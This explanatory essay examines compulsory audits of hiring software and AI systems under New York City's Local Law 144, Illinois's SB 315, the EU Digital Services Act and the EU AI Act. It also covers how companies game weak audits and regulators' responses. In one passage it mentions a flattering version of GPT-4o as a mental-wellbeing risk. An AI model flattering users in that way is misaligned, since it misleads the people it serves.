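Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits, or about 2%, were below 0.8. (The paper gives the share above 0.8 as 96%, but its own count implies nearly 98%.) The tools may have been fair, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several also had clients who had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then decided not to post it. Another employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 in two demographic categories. The researchers don't know why, and the employer may have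 stopped using the tool in New York.

### What the published audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 116 audits, each covering one tool and one type of job, in 44 reports. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published one, although an industry report found that more than 98% use software to manage applications, often with automated features.

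| What the researchers found | Share |
|---|---|
| Audits with at least one impact ratio below 0.8 | 53% |
| Audits with at least one ratio above 1, which the law's definition rules out | 54% |
| Audits missing the race or sex of some applicants | 83% |
| Audits with no identifiable date of first use, which employers must disclose | 86% |
| Reports based on real applicants | 75% |
| Reports based on test data | 16% |

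The 53% in the table and the 2% in *Null Compliance* can both be right because the studies counted different things. The 386 ratios in *Null Compliance* came from 13 reports, or about 30 per report. If 2.3% of ratios fall below 0.8 at random, a report with 30 ratios has about a 50% chance of containing at least one. Some low ratios may be due to chance, particularly in small groups. Gerchick and colleagues found no low ratios between men and women overall; all the low ratios they found involved race, or race and sex together.

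The more serious problem is that many published ratios reveal little about the employer that posted them. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose ten employers each have 100 male and 100 female applicants. Nine of them select 40 men and 38 women, while the tenth selects 40 men and 24 women. The tenth employer has a ratio of 0.6 but can publish the pooled ratio of 0.92.

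Readers usually can't tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted it. Gerchick and colleagues found "silent duplicates", their term for identical results that appeared without explanation in different employers' audits. The reports that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted on HireVue tools seemed to share some underlying analysis. Pooling data across employers might explain this and would be legal, but the reports did not make clear whether it had happened.

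Auditors may use test data when there are too few real applicants for a statistically meaningful audit. One audit used scores from a random number generator and another used data that produced the same selection rate for every group, so neither can show how a tool treats real people.

Missing demographic data can also change the result. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9, but the auditor doesn't know the sex of another 50 applicants. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the selection rate for women would be 45 out of 150, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.6. If it selected them all, the ratio would be 1.27. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. This assumption is extreme, since the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed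 instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

The audits in *Null Compliance* also omitted 20% of impact ratios under the city's 2% exemption for small groups, mostly those for Indigenous people.

Some companies nevertheless drew sweeping conclusions. One developer wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". One auditor gave tools a "pass" even when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

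An accurate audit could also miss discrimination at a particular stage of hiring or in a particular type of job. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) examined Barcelona's public employment agency, where women made up nearly the same share of those hired (49.8%) as of registered jobseekers (51.5%), but the impact ratio for shortlisting was 0.786 for jobs with mid-range salaries and 0.758 for full-time jobs. The paper argues that an audit of the kind New York requires would have missed these gaps. Such an audit might have caught some of them, depending on what the auditor examined. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules don't specify whether an audit should cover the tool alone or the whole hiring process.

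### Why a missing audit proves nothing

Two employers can use the same software and have different legal duties. An employer that gives the hiring tool's ranking a weight of 40%, and the interview and work experience 30% each, needs an audit because the ranking has the most weight. An employer that gives the ranking and the interview 35% each, and work experience 30%, doesn't need one because the ranking doesn't outweigh the interview. Each employer decides for itself whether the ranking has the most weight, and applicants can't check.

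Of the 26 employers that replied to Consumer Reports, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. They may have been right. An employer with no published audit may have no hiring software, may have reduced its software's influence on hiring decisions, may never have heard of the law, or may be hiding an unfavourable audit. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation.

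An employer's lawyer may reasonably advise against publishing an audit. Suppose the audit finds a ratio of 0.6, and publishing it would raise the chance of losing a $2 million discrimination case by five percentage points. Publishing then has an expected cost of $100,000. If there is a 1% chance that the city will impose a full year's maximum fine of $547,500, withholding the audit has an expected cost of only $5,475. Publishing would be less expensive only if the chance of that fine were above about 18%. These numbers are invented, but *Null Compliance* makes the same argument about the incentives. The researchers could not prove that employers were withholding bad results, but withholding would explain why so few audits were published and why their results were good.

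Setting a minimum impact ratio would make this worse if employers could still decide whether the law covered them, because those whose tools fell below the minimum would have even more reason to claim an exemption. *Null Compliance* recommends covering any system that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer gives the result. Gerchick and colleagues would also require employers to register an audit with the city before using a covered tool, and have the city publish all audits in one place. With both changes, a missing audit would be much stronger evidence of a violation.

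### What the state's auditors found

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, reviewed DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective" in a December 2025 report. DCWP had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. These concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the way companies had posted the results, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits and carried out every audit in which Gerchick and colleagues found silent duplicates.

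The Comptroller found 17 potential violations, and nobody has established that all of them broke the law. But the 32 companies had all published audits, so they were probably more law-abiding than average. The comparison doesn't cover companies that should have published an audit and didn't.

DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find those companies, but applicants often don't know that software rejected them, let alone whether the software needed an audit. In January 2024, the department said it had received no complaints, according to NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. Adam Klein, a lawyer who represents workers, told the newspaper that employers would probably ignore the law without enforcement.

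Complaining was also difficult. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer it was about. A low number of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were complying.

*Null Compliance* states that the law gives DCWP no power to start investigations on its own. The Comptroller concluded that DCWP could look for violations without waiting for complaints but rarely did. DCWP also made little use of its own investigation procedures or of technical experts at another city agency.

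DCWP replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to handle complaints better, review audits more carefully and check whether companies renewed them every year. Renewal was a problem, since Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 follow-ups for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. But DCWP declined to investigate why it received so few complaints, to create a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

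### The case for the law

Local Law 144 helped create a market for audits. Gerchick and colleagues counted 11 auditing firms, although the three busiest produced more than half of the reports. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software that their company, Eticas.ai, built to help employers comply. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* sets out criteria that practising auditors developed for the law. Other cities and states could build on this experience, but the random test data and unexplained duplicates show that a market for audits doesn't guarantee that the audits will be useful.

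The law also led some employers to change how they hire. *Null Compliance* cites one that said it used automated tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* quotes Michael Schulman, a lawyer who had heard of employers giving up AI tools. The software company Paradox.ai said many of its customers had asked about the law.

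*Null Compliance* argues that the law is most likely to do good by making employers measure what their tools do and consider whether they need those tools. A count of published audits would miss this plausible benefit, because an employer might study an unfavourable audit, demand a better tool and never publish anything.

Giving up a biased tool reduces discrimination only if the replacement is fairer. Some of Schulman's clients worried they would reach fewer diverse candidates without AI, because finance companies have often hired through alumni associations and word of mouth. These clients may have had other reasons to keep their software, but the concern is reasonable. Neither *Null Compliance* nor *Auditing the Audits* could measure whether discrimination rose or fell, and neither documents a case in which a developer repaired a tool because of the law.

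Connecticut has drawn on New York City's law for its own rules on hiring software, which take effect in October 2027. Those rules require notices but not bias audits, according to *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026).

### Enforcement in 2026

DCWP has become more aggressive under Sam Levine, who took over as commissioner after Zohran Mamdani's election as mayor. Levine previously ran consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission. In February, DCWP (2026) announced citywide inspections of employment agencies and notices to more than 270 of them. The campaign targeted agencies that prey on jobseekers, but it showed that the department was willing to check a whole industry.

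In the autumn, Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that DCWP now has a bigger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. The law firm advises companies to list any automated hiring tools they use.

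It is less clear how much of this effort has gone into Local Law 144. In August, Cunningham and Witt still said enforcement would tighten "if" DCWP carried out the Comptroller's recommendations. Better reviews of published audits would mainly affect employers that already publish them. To reach the others, DCWP would have to ask employers what software they use and how much weight they give it. Before Levine took over, the department refused to create a process for finding such violations, and he could still reverse that decision.

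## How do other compulsory regimes change developers' incentives?

New York City lets employers decide whether their hiring software needs an audit. Laws aimed at larger companies specify more clearly who needs one. Illinois will soon require the biggest frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms and search engines, already requires yearly audits of the largest ones. The EU's AI Act, however, lets most developers of high-risk systems assess themselves.

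| | Illinois's SB 315 | EU Digital Services Act | EU AI Act, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and revenue above $500 million in the previous year | At least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and designation by the European Commission | Use in a listed area, such as recruitment or credit, or in a regulated product, such as a medical device |
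| Standard | The Act's rules on severe risks, including the developer's own safety framework | The Act's duties, including a duty to assess and reduce "systemic risks" | The Act's requirements for high-risk systems |
| Auditor | An outsider hired by the developer | An outsider hired by the company | Usually the developer itself |
| Publicity | Summary and redacted report | Risk assessment, audit report and the company's response | No public audit report |
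| Maximum fine | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 6% of worldwide annual turnover | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
| Start | January 1, 2028 | First reports in 2024 | December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 |

For a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million under the DSA, €300 million under the AI Act, and $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

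### Illinois: an audit of the developer's own rules

Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of frontier AI developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). California and New York already regulated these developers. The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the duty to publish a safety framework begins on January 1, 2028. The duty to hire an auditor begins on that same date in 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

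The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a version from before final passage, requires developers to hire an auditor every year. It sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first public reports could appear well after January 2028. The auditor must know about frontier model safety and may see every document reasonably necessary for the work. The developer can require the auditor to read sensitive documents on the developer's premises and take no copies.

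The auditor then reports whether the developer "substantially complied" with the Act's rules on safety frameworks and public reports. The audit also covers internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority. The framework must cover models that the developer uses only internally; the lack of such coverage mattered in the Hugging Face break-in. But the Act addresses catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. An auditor could therefore give a developer a clean report without checking whether its model discriminates against job applicants.

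Illinois can fine developers for breaking their own frameworks, which gives developers a reason to promise less. Suppose one company promises that outside experts will test every new model for at least three weeks. If it rushes a release to keep up with a rival and gives them only two weeks, the auditor should report the lapse, and the attorney general can sue. A company that promised only "appropriate external testing" could give its experts two days and pass the audit. The law makes such vague promises somewhat harder by listing ten subjects that every framework must cover. It also requires a developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it sets no minimum amount of testing.

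A developer that does the work well gets a public report it can show to customers and, if necessary, to a jury. It may also discover problems before the attorney general does, and Levi and colleagues suggest a trial audit before the duty takes effect. A developer that does the minimum might spend $300,000 on the lightest kind of audit described in *Frontier AI Auditing*, measure itself against a vague framework and publish much the same conclusion as a developer that did the work well.

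Readers may have trouble telling the two apart. The developer can redact the published report to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why. The audit clause entitles even the attorney general only to a redacted copy. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. However, nothing in the text stops a developer from replacing an auditor who criticises it.

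### What the Digital Services Act audits found

The DSA requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess each year the risks that their services and algorithms create, take measures against those risks and pay for an independent audit. Companies have already replaced auditors under this regime. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) lists the risks, which include illegal content and harm to human rights, elections, children and users' mental well-being. Auditors give a separate opinion on each duty. Google notes in its response to its second audit that an opinion of "negative" or "positive with comments" should come with recommendations and, where applicable, a timetable.

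*Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten, 2026) gives results from the first two rounds, which seem to show progress.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | 19 | 23 |
| Positive opinions | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative opinions | 11% | 6% |

In 2024, every service except Wikipedia received at least one negative opinion. In 2025, 19 services received at least one, and Snapchat and the pornography site Stripchat received none. Two others, Temu and XNXX, had not published their reports with the rest. Content moderation drew the most negative opinions that year, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports*.

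Gjorgjiev and colleagues see measurable improvements in compliance. They work for KPMG, which carries out some of the audits. The figures could also have improved because auditors reached no conclusion in more cases. The three kinds of opinion add up to 100% in both years, so the percentages seem to leave out those cases. Suppose auditors give 100 opinions, 11 of them negative, and the next year they reach no conclusion in five of those 11 cases. Six of the remaining 95 opinions, or about 6%, are then negative, although no company has improved.

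Auditors do withhold opinions, particularly on the most important duties. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reviews all 19 reports from the first round to see how auditors judged the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. The large accountancy firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG did 17 of the audits. Most auditors checked whether a company had a documented process and whether its paperwork matched the law, and most opinions on these duties were positive.

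For example, a platform must assess risks before launching any feature likely to have a "critical impact" on them. The auditors of Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer internal policies on when to do this. They would have had to decide what counts as critical before naming a feature that should have been assessed, and the law doesn't define the term. Albert observes that this leaves companies largely free to set the standard by which auditors judge them.

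### The auditor that X replaced

The European Contact Group, a coalition of accountancy firms, advised auditors that they should often give no opinion on a duty if the Commission was already investigating the company over it. The coalition said this was because the Commission might have evidence the auditor hadn't seen. Albert suspects that the firms were also worried about liability if the Commission later contradicted them. In the first round, auditors withheld opinions on systemic risk for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

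FTI Consulting, which audited X, did not follow this advice. It gave X negative opinions on systemic risk, the only ones any company received in that round. FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected these risks. X told FTI it had a separate assessment of its data risks, but never produced it. X also had a policy of leaving borderline posts up but showing them to fewer people. FTI criticised X for treating this policy only as a safeguard, when it could create risks too.

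X refused to carry out the recommendations, citing the Commission's investigation and uncertainty about what the law required. For the second round, it hired BDO, a member of the coalition. BDO gave no opinion on the duties under investigation. The timing of the change was convenient for X, though it was entitled to change auditors, and some EU audit rules require companies to do so periodically because auditors can become too friendly with long-term clients. Barring companies from dismissing an auditor for several years after a negative opinion would remove the benefit of switching while still allowing planned rotation.

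### When the regulator does its own tests

The Commission has shown that a lenient audit, or none, doesn't protect a company. It fined X €120 million in December 2025 for misleading users with its verification badges and for poor transparency about advertising. In 2026 it imposed larger fines for failures in risk assessment.

In May 2026, the European Commission fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act. According to *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu had based its 2024 risk assessment on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own site. The Commission had an outside organisation buy products there. A very high percentage of the chargers it selected failed basic safety tests, and many baby toys contained excessive levels of chemicals or had parts that a child could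 choke on. Temu had also not properly examined how its recommendations and paid influencers could spread illegal products.

Temu had produced a risk assessment, so a check that one existed would have found nothing wrong. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said that risk assessments "are not box‐ticking exercises". The Commission's announcement cites product tests, customs data and Temu's own documents as evidence, but doesn't mention an audit report.

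The European Commission's *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes similar failures at AliExpress, which had also done too little to reduce the risk. AliExpress's auditor had withheld its opinion on these duties in the first round of audits. The fine was the largest so far under the DSA. *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that AliExpress called the decision disproportionate.

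These fines give companies more reason to work carefully than the audits do. A company that does the minimum saves money on research and can usually find an auditor who will accept its paperwork. But if the Commission may buy the products itself, the company gains by finding the dangerous chargers first. The Commission works slowly, though. It opened its case against Temu in October 2024 and took 19 months to reach a decision, and customers kept buying during that time.

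The third round of reports, published from late 2026, shows that a negative opinion alone may not make a company change its practices. Pornhub again refused to verify the age of every visitor, arguing that this would create privacy risks and send people to less safe sites. FTI rejected the argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026).

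Generative AI is also becoming a larger part of these reports. Google added risks to people who use AI when thinking about suicide or form unhealthy relationships with chatbots. X acknowledged that AI makes fake intimate images cheaper to produce, but mostly discussed images made elsewhere, even though the Commission was investigating images made by X's own chatbot, Grok.

OpenAI will soon have to write such reports about ChatGPT. According to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026), the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on August 31, 2026, and OpenAI must comply by January 2027. Because the DSA covers harm to mental well-being, an assessment could address problems like the flattering version of GPT-4o, which would be hard to fit into Illinois's definition of catastrophic risk.

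### Self-assessment under the EU AI Act

The hiring software company has too few users for the DSA and too little computing power for SB 315, but the AI Act will cover its ranking tool if it sells in Europe. Before putting the tool on sale there, the company will have to do a conformity assessment, which checks that a product meets legal requirements. The European Commission's *Article 43* makes this an internal check, without an outside assessor, for most of the listed uses, including recruitment.

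Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* describes a procedure in which the company confirms that its quality management system meets the EU AI Act's requirements, compares its technical documents with the rules for high-risk systems, and checks its design and development process. This resembles an internal audit under SMACTR, except that the law sets the standard.

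Developers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, can also assess themselves if they fully apply the relevant European technical standards. Otherwise, they need a notified body, an organisation that a government has approved to check products. This gives them a reason to adopt the standards, because they can then avoid an outside assessment. Before the 2026 amendments, Article 43 also let the Commission extend outside assessment to hiring tools and the other listed uses, after considering how well self-assessment was working and whether there were enough notified bodies.

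A company that takes its self-assessment seriously gets a safer product and good records in case an authority investigates. But it gets no outside opinion to show customers, so it may struggle to distinguish itself from a rival that filled in the same documents hastily. Article 99 of the Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of developers' duties. If a large software company thinks there is a 1% chance of a €15 million fine, its expected cost is €150,000, which may be less than the cost of doing the assessment properly.

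The developer must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. For a system that keeps learning in use, changes that the developer planned and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. This gives developers a reason to plan ahead, but it may also tempt them to describe future changes as broadly as possible.

The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for recruitment and many other listed uses, and August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and machinery. It explains that the technical standards, the assessment system and the Commission's guidelines weren't ready. The amendment entered into force on July 27, 2026, and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters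 Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to treat it as a general pause. Still, companies that prepared for the original date paid for the work well before rivals that waited, which may lead other companies to delay preparing for the next deadline.

### A mandate changes what companies compete on

Making audits compulsory can solve the prisoner's dilemma in which each developer skips an audit for fear of releasing its product after a rival. In the earlier example, a developer whose rival did an audit gained $400,000 by skipping its own and $340,000 by doing one. Any expected penalty above $60,000 for skipping makes auditing the better choice, whatever the rival does. If the fine were Illinois's maximum of $1 million for a first violation, a chance of enforcement just above 6% would be enough.

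But developers can still compete in the same way over the quality of the audit. Suppose the law accepts the superficial audit from the earlier example, which costs $20,000, finds 5% of serious faults and causes no delay. If a developer buys it while its rival spends four weeks on a thorough one, the developer gains $420,000, including the profit it takes from the rival, compared with $340,000 if it also chooses the thorough audit. If both choose the superficial audit, they comply with the law, but each gains only $20,000, which is $320,000 less than if both had chosen the thorough one.

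To prevent this, the law has to discourage superficial work, either by specifying what auditors must test or by having someone repeat part of their work. Specifying the tests makes results easier to compare but encourages companies to ignore everything else. Repeating part of the work, as the Commission effectively did when it had Temu's products tested, lets companies choose their own methods but requires a regulator with money and experts.

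### Pollution plans in 14 American states

A law can reduce harm without dictating methods or results. In the 1990s, 14 American states passed laws that required factories to review their production and write goals and procedures for reducing the risks from toxic chemicals. The laws did not specify how much pollution to cut or how to cut it. Scholars call this management-based regulation, and SB 315's safety frameworks work much the same way.

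In *Are management-based regulations effective?*, Bennear (2007) compared manufacturing plants covered by such regulations with plants that weren't, using records from just over 31,000 plants. The total weight of toxic chemicals released fell more at the covered plants, which were also more likely to practise source reduction (creating less waste in the first place).

This is encouraging evidence that compulsory planning can have effects beyond paperwork. But the states chose whether to pass these laws, so stricter inspections or public pressure in the same states could explain part of the difference. Weight is also an imperfect measure of harm, since a pound of one chemical can be far more dangerous than a pound of another.

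The data came from the Toxics Release Inventory, a national register to which plants report their own releases. A plant can therefore appear cleaner just by changing its reporting. Bennear also examined whether covered plants reported fewer chemicals, which could make pollution seem to fall. A separate study of pollution prevention plans, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, notes that stronger monitoring can raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports.

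Factories may also have had more to gain from planning than AI developers do. A plant that wastes less of a chemical buys less of it, so a review can pay for itself. Repairing a hiring tool mostly benefits applicants, who aren't the developer's customers. Researchers could measure the effect of the pollution laws only because plants in every state, including states without such a law, reported the same kind of figure.

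AI has no equivalent register. Illinois will publish yearly reports on critical safety incidents from 2029, but the information will be anonymous and combined across companies, so researchers won't be able to compare developers. A few standard figures from every developer, such as the number of serious faults found and the time taken to repair them, would make a study like Bennear's possible. Someone would have to check these figures, because a developer that searched less thoroughly would report fewer faults.

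### Who wants compulsory audits

OpenAI and Anthropic both backed Illinois's law, though OpenAI had earlier favoured voluntary commitments on some issues. Anthropic used to emphasise improving tests through repeated trials, but now calls for binding audits.

Both companies may sincerely want safer competition, but they also have less to lose from the law than most developers. They had the two highest scores in Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments, so rivals would probably have to change more. They already publish system cards, which can replace SB 315's separate report on a new model if they contain the required information. The law's fines are also small for companies of their size. Their support is therefore better evidence that they find the law acceptable than that it is strict enough.

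Trade associations object that compulsory audits are expensive, that the standards are immature and that state laws may conflict. Cost is their weakest argument against SB 315. A fee of $600,000, the top of the range that *Frontier AI Auditing* gives for the lightest audit, would be about 0.12% of the smallest covered company's revenue. The argument is stronger for a small seller of hiring software, because the same fee could exceed its annual profit.

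The objection about standards is much stronger. SB 315 tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but few exist for frontier models. The EU postponed its high-risk rules partly because its standards were late, and the first DSA audits show how auditors behave without clear benchmarks. But standards can develop after audits begin. In July 2025, the Commission published guidelines on protecting children online, and by the 2026 round most companies were comparing their measures with them. Meta, for example, claimed to have "fully integrated" them. An auditor can test that claim against a published text, which wasn't possible in 2024.

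Lawyers disagree about how seriously state laws conflict. Levi and colleagues describe an emerging patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) considers the laws in California, New York and Illinois similar enough to amount to a national standard in practice. The differences seem manageable. Illinois and New York give developers 72 hours to report a serious incident and California gives them 15 days, so reporting within 72 hours meets all three deadlines. The audit adds more work, but developers need one only once a year, and no other state requires a different one.

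Civil society groups are more worried that audits will be weak. Liberties, a European civil liberties organisation, compared the first two rounds of DSA risk assessments and found no meaningful progress in how companies described and addressed threats to elections and public debate. Albert, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam's DSA Observatory, warns that even a critical audit can put too much weight on documents and procedures. Albert calls on the Commission to clarify what it expects from audits of systemic risk, which would also address part of the industry's complaint about standards.

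### California, Congress and the future of the Illinois audit

California came close to requiring audits before Illinois did. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have made developers of the largest models hire an auditor every year. Legislators dropped a similar requirement from SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier developers, before passing it. California's 2026 laws regulate auditors without making developers hire them. The big Californian developers will still need an audit if they offer their models in Illinois.

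Congress could change this, but none of the federal drafts on frontier AI that circulated in 2026 had become law by early December. SB 315 allows a developer to follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead if the state's emergency management agency designates it as equivalent. To qualify, the federal rules must include independent audits that are at least as demanding as Illinois's or substantially equivalent to them. A developer that chooses this route and then breaks the federal rules also violates the Illinois Act.

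That provision protects the audit only while Illinois is free to apply its own law. The Trump administration strongly opposes state regulation of AI developers, as Levi and colleagues point out, and Congress could override the state's rules without replacing them with an audit requirement. A developer that expects this to happen before 2028 has a reason to delay hiring an auditor, although a trial audit would still help it find problems.
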